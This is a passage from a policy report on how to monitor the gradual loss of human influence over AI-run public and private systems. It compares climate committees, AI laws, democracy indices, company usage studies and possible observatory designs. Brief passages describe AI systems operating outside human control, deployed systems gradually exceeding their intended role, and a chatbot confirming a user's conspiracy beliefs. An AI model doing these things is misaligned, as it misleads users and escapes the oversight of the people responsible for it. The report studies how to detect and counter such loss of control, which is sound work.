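In October 2025 the Conservative leader, Kemi Badenoch, promised to repeal the Climate Change Act if her party won power. Reform UK also opposes the net zero target. The Act was still in force in late 2026. Parliament had approved the seventh carbon budget, for 2038 to 2042, by early June that year, according to Zemo Partnership's *Government publishes response to Seventh Carbon Budget + receives approval from Parliament* (2026). In November the prime minister, Andy Burnham, recommitted Britain to the 2050 target but said the old consensus on climate had gone, according to LBC's *Burnham commits to 2050 net zero target*.

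Repealing the whole Act would abolish the committee along with the target, because the Act created both. A monitor of human influence might be safer if a separate law established it. But the child poverty commission shows that a monitor may achieve little once its target is gone.

Some critics object more to the committee's influence than to the target. In *The Climate Change Committee is no longer just an advisory body* (2021), Annabel Denham of the Institute of Economic Affairs, a free-market think tank, argues that the committee has expanded into more and more areas of life and behaves like a campaign group. Averchenkova and colleagues found little evidence that the committee's analysis had become politicised, but Denham's point about scope would apply strongly to a monitor of human influence, which could comment on courts, schools, banks and the army.

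New Zealand copied much of the British model in 2019. Its Climate Change Commission monitors progress each year, and the climate minister must respond to the report within three months. The commission later advised a stricter methane target, but in October 2025 the government announced that it would weaken the existing one, and Parliament passed the change that December. The required cut by 2050 fell from 24–47% to 14–24%. In November 2025 the government announced that it would also stop the commission from advising on the government's plans for reducing emissions. The commission could still report failures, but it would have less chance to influence a plan before ministers adopted it.

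In March 2024 the British committee concluded that Scotland could no longer credibly meet its goal of cutting emissions by 75% by 2030. The Scottish Government acted on the warning, but it did so by dropping the goal within weeks and changing the law to match the shortfall. It still has its own legal duty to answer the committee, which it fulfilled after a report in February 2026.

Ireland's legal climate target and planning deadline have not been enough to keep its climate policy on schedule. The law requires the government to update its climate plan every year, but the 2026 plan was still unpublished in November, according to The Irish Times' *Delay of 2026 Climate Action Plan branded ‘absolute joke’* (2026). The climate minister has said that Ireland is unlikely to reach its 2030 target.

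### Who must answer reports under AI law?

New York's RAISE Act, which regulates developers of the most advanced AI models, creates an oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services. The office must publish an annual report, but the law does not appear to require the governor, the legislature or anyone else to respond to it.

California's 2025 law on advanced models is similar. The state's emergency services office must produce an annual summary of serious safety incidents, without identifying the companies. The technology department must advise the legislature each year on whether the law's definitions need updating. The legislature does not have to respond to the summary or the advice.

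The EU's AI Act requires the European Commission to review the law's lists of banned and high-risk uses every year and report to the European Parliament and the member states. These reviews could be useful for proposing new safeguards, but the Commission would be assessing a law that it helps to enforce, and no independent body would have a right to a reply.

None of these laws requires the reports to cover human influence. Adding a duty to respond would be fairly simple. New York could, for example, require the governor to answer each of the office's recommendations within 90 days and state whether she accepts it. That would be stricter than section 37. It would be much harder to agree on a target for the office to measure progress against.

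### What could trigger action without a target?

One possible basis is a right that people already have under EU data protection law, which gives them some protection against significant decisions made entirely by software. Where the law allows such decisions, the person affected can usually ask for a human to intervene and can contest the result. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice extended this protection to automated credit scores that lenders rely on heavily. A monitor could test whether the right works by following a sample of people who use it, and could judge a bank or ministry by the standard legislators have already set. But the rule may not cover a decision that an official has approved, even if that official approves every proposal without reading it.

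A change over time could also trigger the duty to respond. For example, a benefits office might be able to return to manual processing within three months in 2027 but need a year by 2030. That increase would show that the office had become more dependent on its software, even if nobody agreed on the ideal figure. The law could require the minister to explain the change to parliament before the office dismissed any more caseworkers. Responding to a false alarm would take some officials a few weeks, while replacing experienced staff could take years.

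A monitor could also use the Climate Change Committee's method to grade each ministry's plan for working without its main AI system. The Committee checks whether planned emissions cuts have funding and a timetable, then sorts them into those with credible plans, some risks, significant risks or insufficient plans. A monitor could grade the ministries' plans before any system failed, and without deciding how much automation was too much.

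At first, these triggers should probably lead only to an explanation or a review, because the measures are still too uncertain to justify automatic penalties. But a review may achieve no more than a reply under section 37, so the law should at least let parliament delay an irreversible step until the review is complete.

### The risk of manipulation

A published threshold gives officials a reason to improve the number without improving what it measures. Suppose a ministry must give a human review to 90% of the people who request one. It receives 10,000 requests and reviews 8,500, so it fails. If it reclassifies 600 of the unanswered requests as "withdrawn", it has reviewed 8,500 of 9,400, just over 90%, and passes.

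Governments can also loosen the rules for counting progress towards a target without changing the target itself. A 2025 decision let carmakers count plug-in hybrids towards their electric vehicle targets using older, inaccurate emissions ratings, which made the same headline percentage easier to reach. The Climate Change Committee criticised the decision.

Honest revisions can have a similar effect. After statisticians revised Britain's emissions record, including the figure for 1990, the government's plan narrowly missed a 2035 pledge that it would otherwise have met, even though no policy had changed. Early measures of human influence would also need frequent revision, so a result could go from meeting a threshold to missing it for equally technical reasons.

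The monitor would do better to publish the threshold and keep the sample secret. It could follow real complaints without telling the offices which ones, then compare the results with the official figures. Offices would find it harder to manipulate their results if the threshold were secret, but parliament could not check whether the monitor was applying it fairly, and ministers could claim they had never known what was expected of them. The monitor could also have the power to order a review on its own judgment when an office met the threshold but other evidence looked bad, though this discretion would give ministers more reason to accuse it of bias.

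## What can academic and company monitors add?

Universities and companies can publish measurements without waiting for a law, and no minister can redefine their indicators. University researchers are largely free to report what they find, but they rarely have data on how people use AI. AI companies have that data and choose how much to release. Political scientists have long rated democracies without measuring democracy directly, so their methods are a useful starting point.

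### How V-Dem rates democracy

Varieties of Democracy (V-Dem) is a research project based at the University of Gothenburg in Sweden. Its dataset covers more than 600 features of politics in 202 countries and territories from 1789 to 2025, according to *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026).

V-Dem relies on experts because the law often doesn't show what happens in practice. Anyone can look up whether a legislature has the right to investigate the government, but judging whether it does so requires knowledge of the country. Similarly, a right to human review of an AI system's decisions may exist on paper while the reviewers approve everything.

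V-Dem turns the experts' opinions into scores in four steps:

1. About five experts answer each question for each country and year, usually by choosing from a short scale, such as 0 to 4.
2. Some experts also rate several countries, or invented cases called anchoring vignettes. Everyone who rates a vignette has the same information, so their scores show how strict they are.
3. A statistical model adjusts for differences in strictness and gives more weight to experts who seem more reliable.
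4. V-Dem publishes a best estimate and a range that has a 68% probability of containing the true value. It treats a change as significant only if the old and new ranges don't overlap.

Suppose two experts rate the same invented country, and one gives it a 3 and the other a 2. If each then gives the same score to the real country they study, the model's estimates for those two countries will be closer together than the raw scores.

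Academic monitors can publish results that are very unwelcome to governments. The United States' score on V-Dem's liberal democracy index, which runs from 0 to 1, fell from 0.79 in 2023 to 0.57 in 2025. An American president can dismiss the head of the Bureau of Labor Statistics but not V-Dem's researchers in Gothenburg. But the US government doesn't have to respond to V-Dem's report.

The choice of average also affects the result. Nord and colleagues report that democracy in 2025 was back to its 1995 level if every country counts equally, but back to its 1978 level if countries are weighted by population. Surveys of AI use by firms and by workers differ for a similar reason, so a monitor should probably publish both kinds of average.

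### Did democracy decline, or did the experts become stricter?

Little and Meng argued in *Measuring Democratic Backsliding* (2024) that the worldwide decline in democracy ratings might partly reflect a change in the experts who assign them. They looked at facts that require little judgment and found few signs of a global decline over the previous decade. Ruling parties were losing elections about as often as they had since the late 1990s, and leaders were not evading term limits more often. More journalists were in prison, but fewer were being killed.

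V-Dem's model can correct for one expert being stricter than another, but it assumes their standards stay constant over time. If years of alarming news made all the experts stricter, scores would fall even in countries where nothing had changed. Little and Meng accept that leaders may instead now be undermining democracy in subtler ways that simple facts don't capture. They think the people who claim a global decline should have to prove it. In a later reply to critics, *What We Do and Do Not Know about Democratic Backsliding*, they wrote that they had meant to provoke a debate, not settle the question.

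Marquardt, Pemstein and colleagues (2025), in *Global Trends and Expert Perceptions*, tested part of this argument on 334 of V-Dem's own experts. Of these, 88% believed that democracy had declined worldwide. The researchers asked about half of them for their view of the global trend first, to put it in their minds, and then asked about the country they knew best. The others answered in the opposite order. On a scale from 0 (a substantial decline) to 1 (a substantial improvement), the results were:

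| Trend in the expert's own country | Asked about the world first | Asked about the world later | Difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Democracy | 0.31 | 0.35 | −0.04 (−0.11 to 0.02) |
| Restaurant quality | 0.63 | 0.71 | −0.08 (−0.14 to −0.02) |

Thinking about global democracy made experts more pessimistic about restaurants but had no statistically significant effect on their views of local democracy. Marquardt and colleagues conclude that experts can separate global from local democracy when they judge their own subject. They also found that the experts' past V-Dem ratings were more closely related to their views of local trends than of global ones.

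This is reassuring but doesn't settle the dispute. The two confidence intervals overlap a great deal, so the experiment can't show that gloom affected the experts' judgments of democracy less than their judgments of restaurants. The order of two questions is also a much weaker influence than ten years of news. Several of the researchers work on V-Dem, although they registered their analyses in advance and consulted Little and Meng on the design.

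Simple facts would be even less adequate for measuring human influence. Kulveit and colleagues worry that elections will continue but have less effect, in which case ruling parties could lose as often as ever. A monitor would therefore need expert judgment, but AI experts hear at least as much alarming news as experts on democracy, which could shift their standards. To check for this, the monitor could ask them to rate the same fictional benefits office every year. If the office's score fell, their standards must have changed. Weitzel, Gerring and colleagues link observable facts to expert scores in *Measuring Backsliding with Observables*, and a monitor could do the same.

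### What outsiders can learn about AI

Stanford University has published the AI Index, a yearly collection of figures on AI research, investment, performance and law, since 2017. Epoch AI, a non-profit research group, tracks the capabilities of AI models and the computing power behind them. Their data help to predict which work people could hand over to AI, but were not designed to measure whether people can take that work back.

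The AI Agent Index, hosted by MIT, comes closer because it records how much control users have over AI agents. For *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) chose 30 widely used agents that could do general work with limited supervision. They searched public documents and websites for 45 pieces of information about each agent, such as when it needs approval and how a user can stop it. They did not test the agents. They gave the developers four weeks to correct the results, but only four of the 30 sent substantive comments.

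Eight of the 45 items concerned safety, evaluation and social impact. Across the 30 agents, that made 240 entries, and the researchers found no public information for 135 of them.

| What Staufer and colleagues found | Agents, out of 30 |
|---|---|
| No published results of the developer's own safety tests | 25 |
| No information about testing by outsiders | 23 |
| No documented practice of telling people by default that they are dealing with AI | 21 |
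| No monitoring of use, or only a notice when the user reaches a limit | 12 |
| No documented way to stop the agent, although it acts autonomously | 4 |

Information was scarcest for the agents that businesses use to automate their work, where it was missing for 66% of safety items, compared with 44% for chat-based agents. A bank or benefits office would probably choose one of these business agents, so the public knows least about the products most likely to make decisions about other people.

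Developers may have safeguards that the documents don't mention, and customers may not use the ones that are documented. For example, HubSpot, an American software company, requires approval for its agents' actions by default, but a customer can let automatically triggered agents work without approval. Only HubSpot or its customers could say how many have done so.

The index can't yet show a trend either, because the 2024 edition covered more agents in less detail and used different criteria. Future editions could keep a few questions the same, particularly those about approval and stopping, even if the list of agents changes.

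### What companies can see

Companies can publish usage figures that outsiders cannot calculate. Anthropic's Economic Index, which began in February 2025, sorts conversations with Claude by the kind of work involved and by whether people work through a task with Claude or hand it over. In September 2025 Anthropic reported that the share of conversations in which users handed over a whole task had risen from 27% to 39% in about eight months. But the figures cover one company's users, and the rise could reflect new users with different habits as well as existing users delegating more.

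For Anthropic's study of conversations that could distort users' judgment, Sharma and colleagues used a week of consumer conversations from December 2025. A small Claude model removed clearly irrelevant ones, such as purely technical conversations, and a larger one rated the potential for harm in the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe.

The most common severe problem was a distorted view of reality, for example when Claude confirmed a user's belief in a conspiracy against them. It appeared in 0.076% of conversations. At that rate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 such cases. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for distortion, compared with less than 1% of those about software.

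In fewer conversations, users showed signs that harm had already happened, such as regret over sending a message that Claude had written for them. Sharma and colleagues consider these figures a lower bound, because many people who regret following advice never return to tell the chatbot.

The ratings are less certain than the sample size suggests. More than 95% of Claude's ratings were within one level of a human's on a four-level scale, but this measure counts "moderate" and "severe" as agreement. Confusing those two levels could considerably change the measured rate of severe cases. The researchers published their instructions to Claude, so another company could repeat the study on its own conversations.

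The study's definition of disempowerment is a bigger limitation for a monitor of human influence. Sharma and colleagues don't count the loss of a skill as disempowerment unless people need that skill to see the world accurately or act on their values. They give the example of someone who can no longer navigate by the stars but has GPS. By this standard, a caseworker who could no longer assess a claim without software might not count as disempowered, even though the office could no longer take the work back. The study also covered only single conversations on the consumer service, so it could not track people over time or examine how businesses used Claude.

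Sharma and colleagues also found that potentially disempowering conversations had become more common in user feedback between late 2024 and late 2025, though they could not establish why. Anthropic deserves credit for publishing this about its own product. But readers can't know which other studies it considered and didn't carry out, or whether it will repeat this one.

AI companies are now creating institutes for research of this kind. Anthropic set up the Anthropic Institute in March 2026. Google and its AI laboratory followed on 16 September with the DeepMind Institute, a forum for their own and outside researchers (Curi, 2026, *Google, DeepMind launch institute to explore AGI*). Its subjects range from safety to giving everyone a stake in the growth AI produces (Constantin, 2026, *Google DeepMind launches the DeepMind Institute*). A company institute could become a useful monitor if the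 company promised to publish the same few figures on fixed dates, whatever they showed. Outsiders would then at least notice if a figure disappeared.

### A legal right to platform data

Researchers who study social media have learned not to rely on companies to share data voluntarily. Twitter, now X, ended free data access for academics in 2023, and Meta closed CrowdTangle, a widely used research tool, in 2024 (Boutopoulou, 2026, *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access*).

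The EU's Digital Services Act gives researchers a legal right to data from the largest online platforms and search engines, those with more than 45 million users in the EU. Article 40 provides two routes, which Marsh and Seiling (2026) explain in *What the X Fine Reveals About Data Access Under Article 40*. Since 2023, researchers have been able to ask a platform directly for public data, and since October 2025 they have also been able to apply through a national regulator for non-public data. In both cases, they must be independent of commercial interests and must need the data to study "systemic risks" in the EU.

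Researchers have struggled to get even public data. In December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers. *How Researchers Won a Legal Fight to Access X's Data* (Alvarado Rincón, Ruf and Bering, 2026) reports that the Commission found X had accepted only 4.7% of access requests. Anyone could buy equivalent access for $5,000 a month. In February 2026 a Berlin court ordered X to give one group, Democracy Reporting International, free access for research before Hungary's election. The group had lost an earlier case about a German election because it waited too long to sue.

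On 15 July the Commission accepted X's promise to provide free data access and handle requests better. Samuel (2026), in *X's Data Access Remedies*, doubts that these changes will last, because the Commission disclosed little about the new process and X may only have wanted to avoid daily penalties.

The route to non-public data is slower still. Most of the platforms are established in Ireland, so the Irish media regulator decides most applications. In 2026 *Article 40(4) Of The Digital Services Act*, a note by the law firm Matheson, said that the regulator had not yet ordered a platform to hand over any data and had reportedly rejected one application. A platform can ask for changes to an order, go to mediation or appeal to the courts. A researcher with a two-year grant could be waiting for much of that time.

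### Does the right cover AI services?

The Digital Services Act has no category for AI services, but it may cover some of them for other reasons. *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act* (Bruns, 2026), a set of notes from a September 2026 conference, records a speaker saying that the EU had newly designated ChatGPT as a search engine because it can search the web. If so, researchers could apply for OpenAI's data on risks such as harm to elections or fundamental rights.

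It is unclear how far this would extend beyond ChatGPT's search function. It probably would not cover a bank that built an OpenAI model into its loan software, because the bank is neither an online platform nor a search engine. This could therefore leave out the decisions that matter most for human influence.

Platforms can also dispute what counts as data, because the Act doesn't define the word. Annabell (2026), in *Regulating a floating signifier*, argues that platforms use this gap to offer only anonymised totals and ready-made datasets. An AI company that did the same could report that users had accepted 90% of an agent's proposals without showing which ones.

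*Why Better Platform Data Won't Show Regulators What They Need to See* (Stravato Emes, 2026) points out that platform data can show what a system did but not how it affected people. A complete log might show that an official approved a refusal after eight seconds, but it would not show whether the official had read the file or was afraid to disagree, so a monitor would also need interviews.

Researchers can bypass the company by asking people to donate their data. EU data protection law lets people obtain the information a company holds about them, which they can then share. Requests to TikTok often produce a list of links that soon stop working. Chatbot records might be more useful, because the conversation itself is the evidence. But volunteers may differ from other users, and many users would not share private conversations.

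### Who pays for outside research

University researchers also need money, which AI companies can provide. Stanford's AI Index has listed Google and OpenAI among its supporters, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, co-directed it for several years. In 2024 OpenAI paid Epoch AI to create FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems for testing AI models. The public learned of this only in December, around the time OpenAI announced its new model's score on the test. OpenAI also had access to most of the problems. Epoch later admitted that it should have been more open. Nobody has shown that the funding changed any results, but it gave people a reason to doubt OpenAI's score.

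Funding can distort research even if every study is honest. Suppose a developer pays ten teams to find out whether office workers still check its software's output. Five teams find that they do and five find that they don't. If the developer renews the grants of four teams from the first group and one from the second, 80% of the teams in the next round will have previously reported findings it liked. A developer can have the same effect by choosing which teams keep free access to its models or data, because a team that loses access may be unable to continue.

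Researchers who take funding from developers could also lose their legal right to data. The Digital Services Act requires researchers to be independent from commercial interests, so a team funded by OpenAI might find it harder to qualify for access to ChatGPT's records.

Disclosure helps readers judge a study but doesn't change which studies get funded. It would be better if several companies paid into a common fund and an independent research council chose the projects, with grants long enough to cover several rounds of measurement. Governments could make the payments compulsory so a company couldn't withdraw after an unwelcome result. The council would then need protection from governments too, particularly if it paid for research on how ministries use AI.

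## One new observatory, or monitoring spread across existing agencies?

The table rates each candidate for monitoring human influence over AI-run systems. It leaves out fiscal councils and Britain's Climate Change Committee, which study other subjects, although a new monitor could copy parts of the laws that established them.

| Candidate | Mandate | Independence | Data powers | Route to action |
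|---|---|---|---|---|
| National statistical offices | Medium: they may measure social conditions, but they ask about AI use and not about who decides | Medium: professional rules protect their methods better than their leaders | Strong: many can compel answers, though some AI surveys are voluntary | Weak: nobody has to respond to a statistic |
| AI safety institutes | Medium in Britain, which studies overreliance; weak in the US, which focuses on security | Weak: ministers can redirect them | Weak: companies cooperate by choice | Medium: findings reach ministers quickly, but need no reply |
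| EU AI Office and its panel | Medium: harm to society counts, but only if particular models cause it | Medium: the panel takes no instructions, but the Commission controls its resources | Strong over model providers, weak over the offices that use the models | Medium: an alert forces a decision, but only about providers |
| OECD | Medium: it tracks AI policy and reported harm | Weak: member governments can approve work before publication | Weak: it relies on the press and voluntary reports | Weak: it can embarrass governments but not bind them |
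| UN scientific panel | Strong: it covers the impacts of all non-military AI | Medium: members serve in a personal capacity, but funding is voluntary | Weak: it can only assess existing research | Weak: no government has to answer |
| IMF | Weak: its reviews concern economic stability | Medium: large members can put pressure on staff | Medium: members owe it economic data, but not records of decisions | Medium: its board discusses each review, but the advice isn't binding |
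| Financial stability authorities | Weak: a bank can be stable with no human loan officers | Medium: central bankers may have to judge their own country | Strong over financial firms | Strong: some recipients must act or explain, and others must obey |
| Public auditors | Medium: they cover government, but not most companies | Strong: their heads are hard to remove | Strong: they can read files and question officials | Medium: parliament receives their reports, but ministers can reject the advice |
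| Academic and company monitors | Weak: they choose their own subjects and can stop | Medium: ministers don't control them, but AI companies may fund them or own the data | Weak for academics; companies see only their own users | Weak: nobody has to respond |

No candidate is strong on all four tests. Public auditors come closest, but they can't normally examine a bank or a landlord. Britain's Joint Committee on Human Rights found similar gaps in the law in September 2026. It called the rules on AI fragmented and warned that people lack effective ways to challenge decisions that involve AI, according to the UK Parliament's *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks*.

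A government could fill the gaps by creating one new body, asking existing agencies to do more, or setting up a small office to assemble what the agencies know.

### The case for a single new body

A single body could apply the same definition of human review to a bank, a school and a benefits office, and compare them. Parliament would also know whom to question about missing figures.

*The Case for a Global AI Observatory (GAIO), 2023*, by Mulgan, Malone and colleagues, sets out a detailed plan for a new observatory modelled on the UN's climate science panel. The observatory would keep a database of incidents and a register of the AI systems with the largest effects, judged by how many people they affect, for how many hours and with what stakes. It would also compile figures on spending and use, and study jobs, education, media and healthcare. It would offer model laws and publish an annual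 report. Carnegie Council's *A Framework for the International Governance of AI* (2023), written with the engineering association IEEE, also called for a global observatory.

Mulgan and colleagues feared that governments would start many unconnected efforts, none with enough weight. Since then, the OECD has built an incident monitor and the UN has appointed its scientific panel, so a new observatory would duplicate some of their work. The register would still be useful because it would rank systems by their effect on people rather than by computing power. The observatory would have to persuade large companies to take part, though Mulgan and colleagues also suggest incentives for whistleblowers.

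The European Parliament has proposed something closer to a monitor of political influence. In November 2026 it voted 405 to 133 for a resolution suggesting an AI observatory to support parliamentary committees. The observatory would examine how AI affects democratic processes and the balance between EU institutions, according to The Brussels Times' *MEPs push for stricter AI oversight in European democracy and governance*. The resolution is not binding, as TRT Haber's *Avrupa Parlamentosu'ndan yapay zeka kullanımına denetim çağrısı* notes. The observatory would also have to be budget-neutral, so its staff would probably be moved from other work. Earlier in the year, a European Parliament committee asked national parliaments what joint analysis they would find useful. If those parliaments contributed their own evidence, the observatory could cover more than the EU's institutions.

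Other politicians want a regulator that would also monitor. In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a US Department of Artificial Intelligence, which would have to approve advanced systems before companies could deploy them, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). The British committee's chair called for a single regulator to set policy, monitor performance and enforce the rules. A regulator could demand records that an observatory would have to request. But it would be evaluating its own policies and might be slow to report that they had failed.

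A new body would take longest to start, because it would need a law, staff and its own rights to access data before it could publish any figures. A hostile government could also close it by removing a single budget line.

### The Office of Technology Assessment, 1972 to 1995

The US Congress once had a single body with a similar purpose, the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA). Congress created it in 1972 to give early warning of technology's benefits and harms, including social and political effects, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Office of Technology Assessment*. Kunkle (1995), in *New Challenge or the Past Revisited?*, attributes its creation mainly to Congress's wish for technical advice from outside the executive branch.

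A board of six senators and six representatives, split evenly between the parties, oversaw the office and could issue subpoenas. Federal agencies had to supply the information the office requested. OTA compared policies without recommending one, and it produced about 750 assessments and other papers. But it could begin an assessment only if a committee chair or the board asked for one, or if its director had consulted the board, so it could not decide on its own to publish the same figures every year.

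By March 1995 OTA had 190 employees and a budget of about $22 million, according to AIP's *On the Edge* (1995). The Foundation for American Innovation's *Office of Technology Assessment* says that Republicans had just won control of both chambers, and that cutting OTA's funding was part of a pledge to reduce congressional staff. Leary (1995) reported in *Congress's Science Agency Prepares to Close Its Doors* that the office was due to close on 30 September.

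The main argument for closing OTA was duplication. Ron Packard, the Republican in charge of the spending bill in the House, said that the Government Accountability Office (GAO) and other bodies could do the same work, although he admitted that OTA had done a good job. Critics also complained that its reports could take 18 months or more and sometimes arrived after Congress had made its decision. Although OTA's board was split equally between the parties, some conservatives considered the agency biased, particularly after it criticised President Reagan's planned missile shield.

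Later events weaken the claim of duplication. GAO published its first assessment under a pilot programme in November 2002, seven years after OTA closed, and had produced only 16 assessments by 2019. OTA had published around 50 items a year, many of them shorter papers. In 2019 GAO opened a larger technology office and planned to expand it from 49 analysts to 140. An existing agency did take over the work, but rebuilding the capacity took more than two decades.

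Congress probably didn't close OTA only to save money. A proposal to cut its budget to $15 million and move its work into Congress's research service failed. Congress never repealed the law that created OTA. In 2019 the House voted to give the office $6 million, but the final budget included nothing for it.

OTA was easy to close because it did only one job. GAO was far larger, with 3,250 employees in 2019, and closing it would also have ended its audits of federal spending. A monitor of human influence would be safer from closure if other people needed its data for their daily work, such as courts using its figures to plan how many appeals they could hear. The complaint about speed matters less for a slow trend, provided the monitor can publish a few fixed figures every year without waiting for a request.

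### Leaving the work to existing agencies

Existing agencies could start sooner than a new observatory, because they already have staff, legal powers and contacts in the fields they cover. The European Medicines Agency runs an AI Observatory that tracks AI uses and research in its field, according to Pharmya's *EMA publishes 2025 AI Observatory report*. *Towards an AI Observatory for the Nuclear Sector* (2025) proposes an annual international survey of AI in nuclear work, but acknowledges that developers may treat new uses as trade secrets. A nuclear regulator that already inspects power stations would see such uses more easily.

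Most of the recent proposals for existing agencies concern jobs. In July 2026 House members introduced their own version of the Senate bill on reporting AI-related layoffs (CBS News, *As AI layoff fears mount, lawmakers weigh a bigger safety net*). That month two senators, one from each party, also called for better data on AI and work. Roll Call's *Lawmakers want better data on AI's workforce impacts* (2026) cites experts who think the biggest change may be in people's tasks rather than in unemployment. A count of layoffs would miss changes in tasks.

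*The EU Needs Dedicated Capacity to Track AI's Impact on Jobs* (Goodger and Wierzbicka, 2026) proposes a unit inside the European Commission's employment department, modelled on Britain's AI Economics Institute. Participants at a Brussels workshop chose four signals for it to track: junior job vacancies, AI exposure and adoption by occupation, changes in how firms are organised, and labour's share of GDP. The unit would publish live dashboards rather than infrequent reports. Because AI companies hold the most reliable usage data, Goodger and Wierzbicka also want researchers to have a legal right to access it. The unit would cover the economic part of gradual disempowerment well, but none of its four signals would show whether people could get a decision reversed.

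If monitoring were spread across existing agencies, they would miss some losses of human influence. Suppose a screening company's software wrongly records that a woman has unpaid debts. A landlord refuses her a flat, a bank refuses her a loan, and the council suspends her housing claim. An auditor could examine the council and a financial regulator the bank, but perhaps nobody would examine the landlord. Each agency might see one unusual complaint, and none would learn that she had spent six months trying to get the same mistake corrected.

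If existing agencies shared the monitoring, any one of them could easily stop doing its part, though abolishing all of them would be difficult. A statistical office under pressure to save money could drop its question about human review and keep its inflation index. Spreading the work this way would cost little at first, but several agencies might pay for similar surveys whose results could not be combined.

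### A small office that assembles the evidence

A coordinating office would leave data collection to the agencies, agree on common definitions with them, combine their results and report to parliament. Twenty or thirty staff might be enough, compared with OTA's 190, but the agencies would still need money for the extra work.

The United States has considered a similar arrangement for technology advice. In a study that Congress requested, the National Academy of Public Administration recommended strengthening existing agencies and adding a small advisory office and a coordinating council. The council would include GAO, the Congressional Research Service and the National Academies. Physics Today's *The dream of a more science-savvy Congress refuses to die* describes the plan and then adds, "Confused yet?" The complaint is fair, because agencies that share a task can blame one another when a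 figure is late or wrong. A law that spread monitoring across agencies would therefore have to name the one responsible for each figure.

In *Signals in the Noise*, Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues (2026) propose an international observatory to detect AI systems operating outside human control. It would be federated, with separate organisations contributing to it, and independent of the leading AI developers. AI safety institutes would help it access confidential data, and charitable funding could pay for it at first. Bollinger and colleagues based their proposal partly on 14 expert interviews and have not tested their detection methods on confirmed cases of lost control.

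Bollinger and colleagues' proposal is still relevant to a slow decline, because it includes legitimately deployed systems that gradually go beyond their intended role. They suggest looking for signs of this in procurement records, budgets and regulatory filings. A coordinating office could use such records to question an agency that had stopped sending data. For example, if a benefits agency renewed its software contract and halved its caseworker budget, the office could ask who now heard appeals.

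The office would depend on the agencies' cooperation. Confidentiality law would prevent a statistical agency from giving it individual answers, so it would have to work mainly with totals. It would need a legal right to those totals, and it could publish a list of every figure that an agency had failed to supply.

A government could abolish a coordinating office even more easily than a large observatory. But if each agency had to publish its own figures before the office combined them, the data would survive, and a university or parliamentary committee could assemble them. Coordination is therefore the best of the three designs for a country with capable auditors and statisticians, but without them the office would have nothing reliable to combine.

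### One indicator from start to finish

Suppose a benefits agency uses software to decide claims, and officials review some of the refusals before they become final. A monitor wants to know how often the officials catch a wrongful refusal. The figures below are invented.

| Step | Responsible body | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Define | Coordinating office, with the statistical office | Counts a refusal as reviewed only if an official read the file and could change the result |
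| Collect | Benefits agency and statistical office | The agency supplies its records; the statistical office counts 400,000 refusals, of which officials reviewed 220,000, or 55% |
| Check | Public auditor | Secretly adds 500 wrongful refusals to the files under review; officials catch 90, or 18% |
| Report | Coordinating office | Publishes both rates and the combined estimate, and sends them to parliament |
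| Answer | Minister responsible for benefits | Accepts the recommendations or gives reasons for rejecting them within 90 days |

If officials review wrongful refusals as often as other refusals, the share they catch is:

0.55 × 0.18 = 0.099, or about 10%

The official review rate is 55%, but officials catch only about one in ten wrongful refusals. If 20,000 of the 400,000 refusals were wrong, officials would correct about 2,000 and leave about 18,000 for claimants to contest. This estimate covers only the first review, and a good appeals system might correct many of the remaining errors.

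With 500 planted files, the 95% range for the catch rate is about 15% to 21%, which gives a combined estimate of roughly 8% to 12%. The estimate also assumes that officials review wrongful refusals as often as other refusals, and an error in that assumption could change the result more than chance would. If the software sent its doubtful cases to officials, they might review 80% of the wrongful refusals and catch 14% of the total. If it made most of its mistakes with high confidence, they might review only 30% and catch about 5% of the total. Auditors could avoid the assumption by planting files among all the refusals, before anyone chose which to review, and measuring the share that officials caught.

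The auditors would also need to plant some correct refusals, because an official who overturned every refusal would catch every error. They could base the test files on real refusals that were overturned on appeal, with invented names and details, so that the test didn't delay anyone's benefit.

The test would be most useful if the auditors repeated it. Suppose officials reviewed 55% of refusals every year, but the share of wrongful refusals they caught among those they reviewed fell from 40% to 18% over six years. The official review rate would stay at 55%, while the share of all wrongful refusals they caught would fall from 22% to about 10%.

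A reply to *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment*, the post that suggested such tests, points out that they tend to cover mistakes the testers already expect. They can also miss organisational failures. An official may notice an error but fear the blame for overruling the software, or may report it and wait months for anyone to act. Auditors could follow each planted case until the agency corrected the decision, and interview officials about the cases they missed.

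### Could a monitor outlast the decline it measures?

A monitor may itself come to rely on AI, as the OECD's incident monitor already does. Bollinger and colleagues used AI tools to help analyse their interviews, though they made the final judgements themselves. They also found that as AI agents prove useful, people check them less carefully and gradually hand over authority they never intended to give, which could also happen with a monitor's analysts.

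Suppose the benefits agency and the monitor use the same company's model, and the model misapplies a rule about part-time earnings. The agency refuses valid claims, and the monitor's software marks the refusals as correct. The published error rate is then too low, even though everyone involved has acted honestly.

The monitor could reduce this danger by using AI to search large amounts of material while people check the most important figures by hand. In the benefits example, checking 500 files at half an hour each would take 250 hours, or about seven weeks for one person. An outside auditor could also plant errors in the monitor's data to test whether it catches them. A director who needed to save money might stop both checks, so the founding law should require them. These checks would work well for simple indicators but less well for complex subjects. For example, if AI systems wrote most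 legislation, analysts might need AI even to read it all.

The objection that governments may stop listening is harder to answer. Kulveit and colleagues argue that a state that needs its citizens less as workers and taxpayers has less reason to respond to them. A monitor relies on parliament, the courts and the press to make ministers act. If those institutions lose influence, the monitor does too, even if its figures are still accurate.

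One reply is to create the monitor while governments still depend on their citizens, and to set out in law its budget and a duty to respond to it. This would help, but Hungary's fiscal council also had strong legal protections, and a majority large enough to remove them did so.

Even a government indifferent to its citizens would want to know whether its own officials could overrule the software, because ministers would not want a supplier's failure to stop them from governing. But it could measure officials' control in secret, and this motive would not lead it to measure whether a claimant can win an appeal.

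The most convincing reply is that people are unlikely to lose influence everywhere at once. They might lose the ability to contest benefit decisions while elections and courts still worked well, and the monitor could use those to get a response. But it would have to raise the alarm early, while the losses were small and the evidence was still open to dispute.

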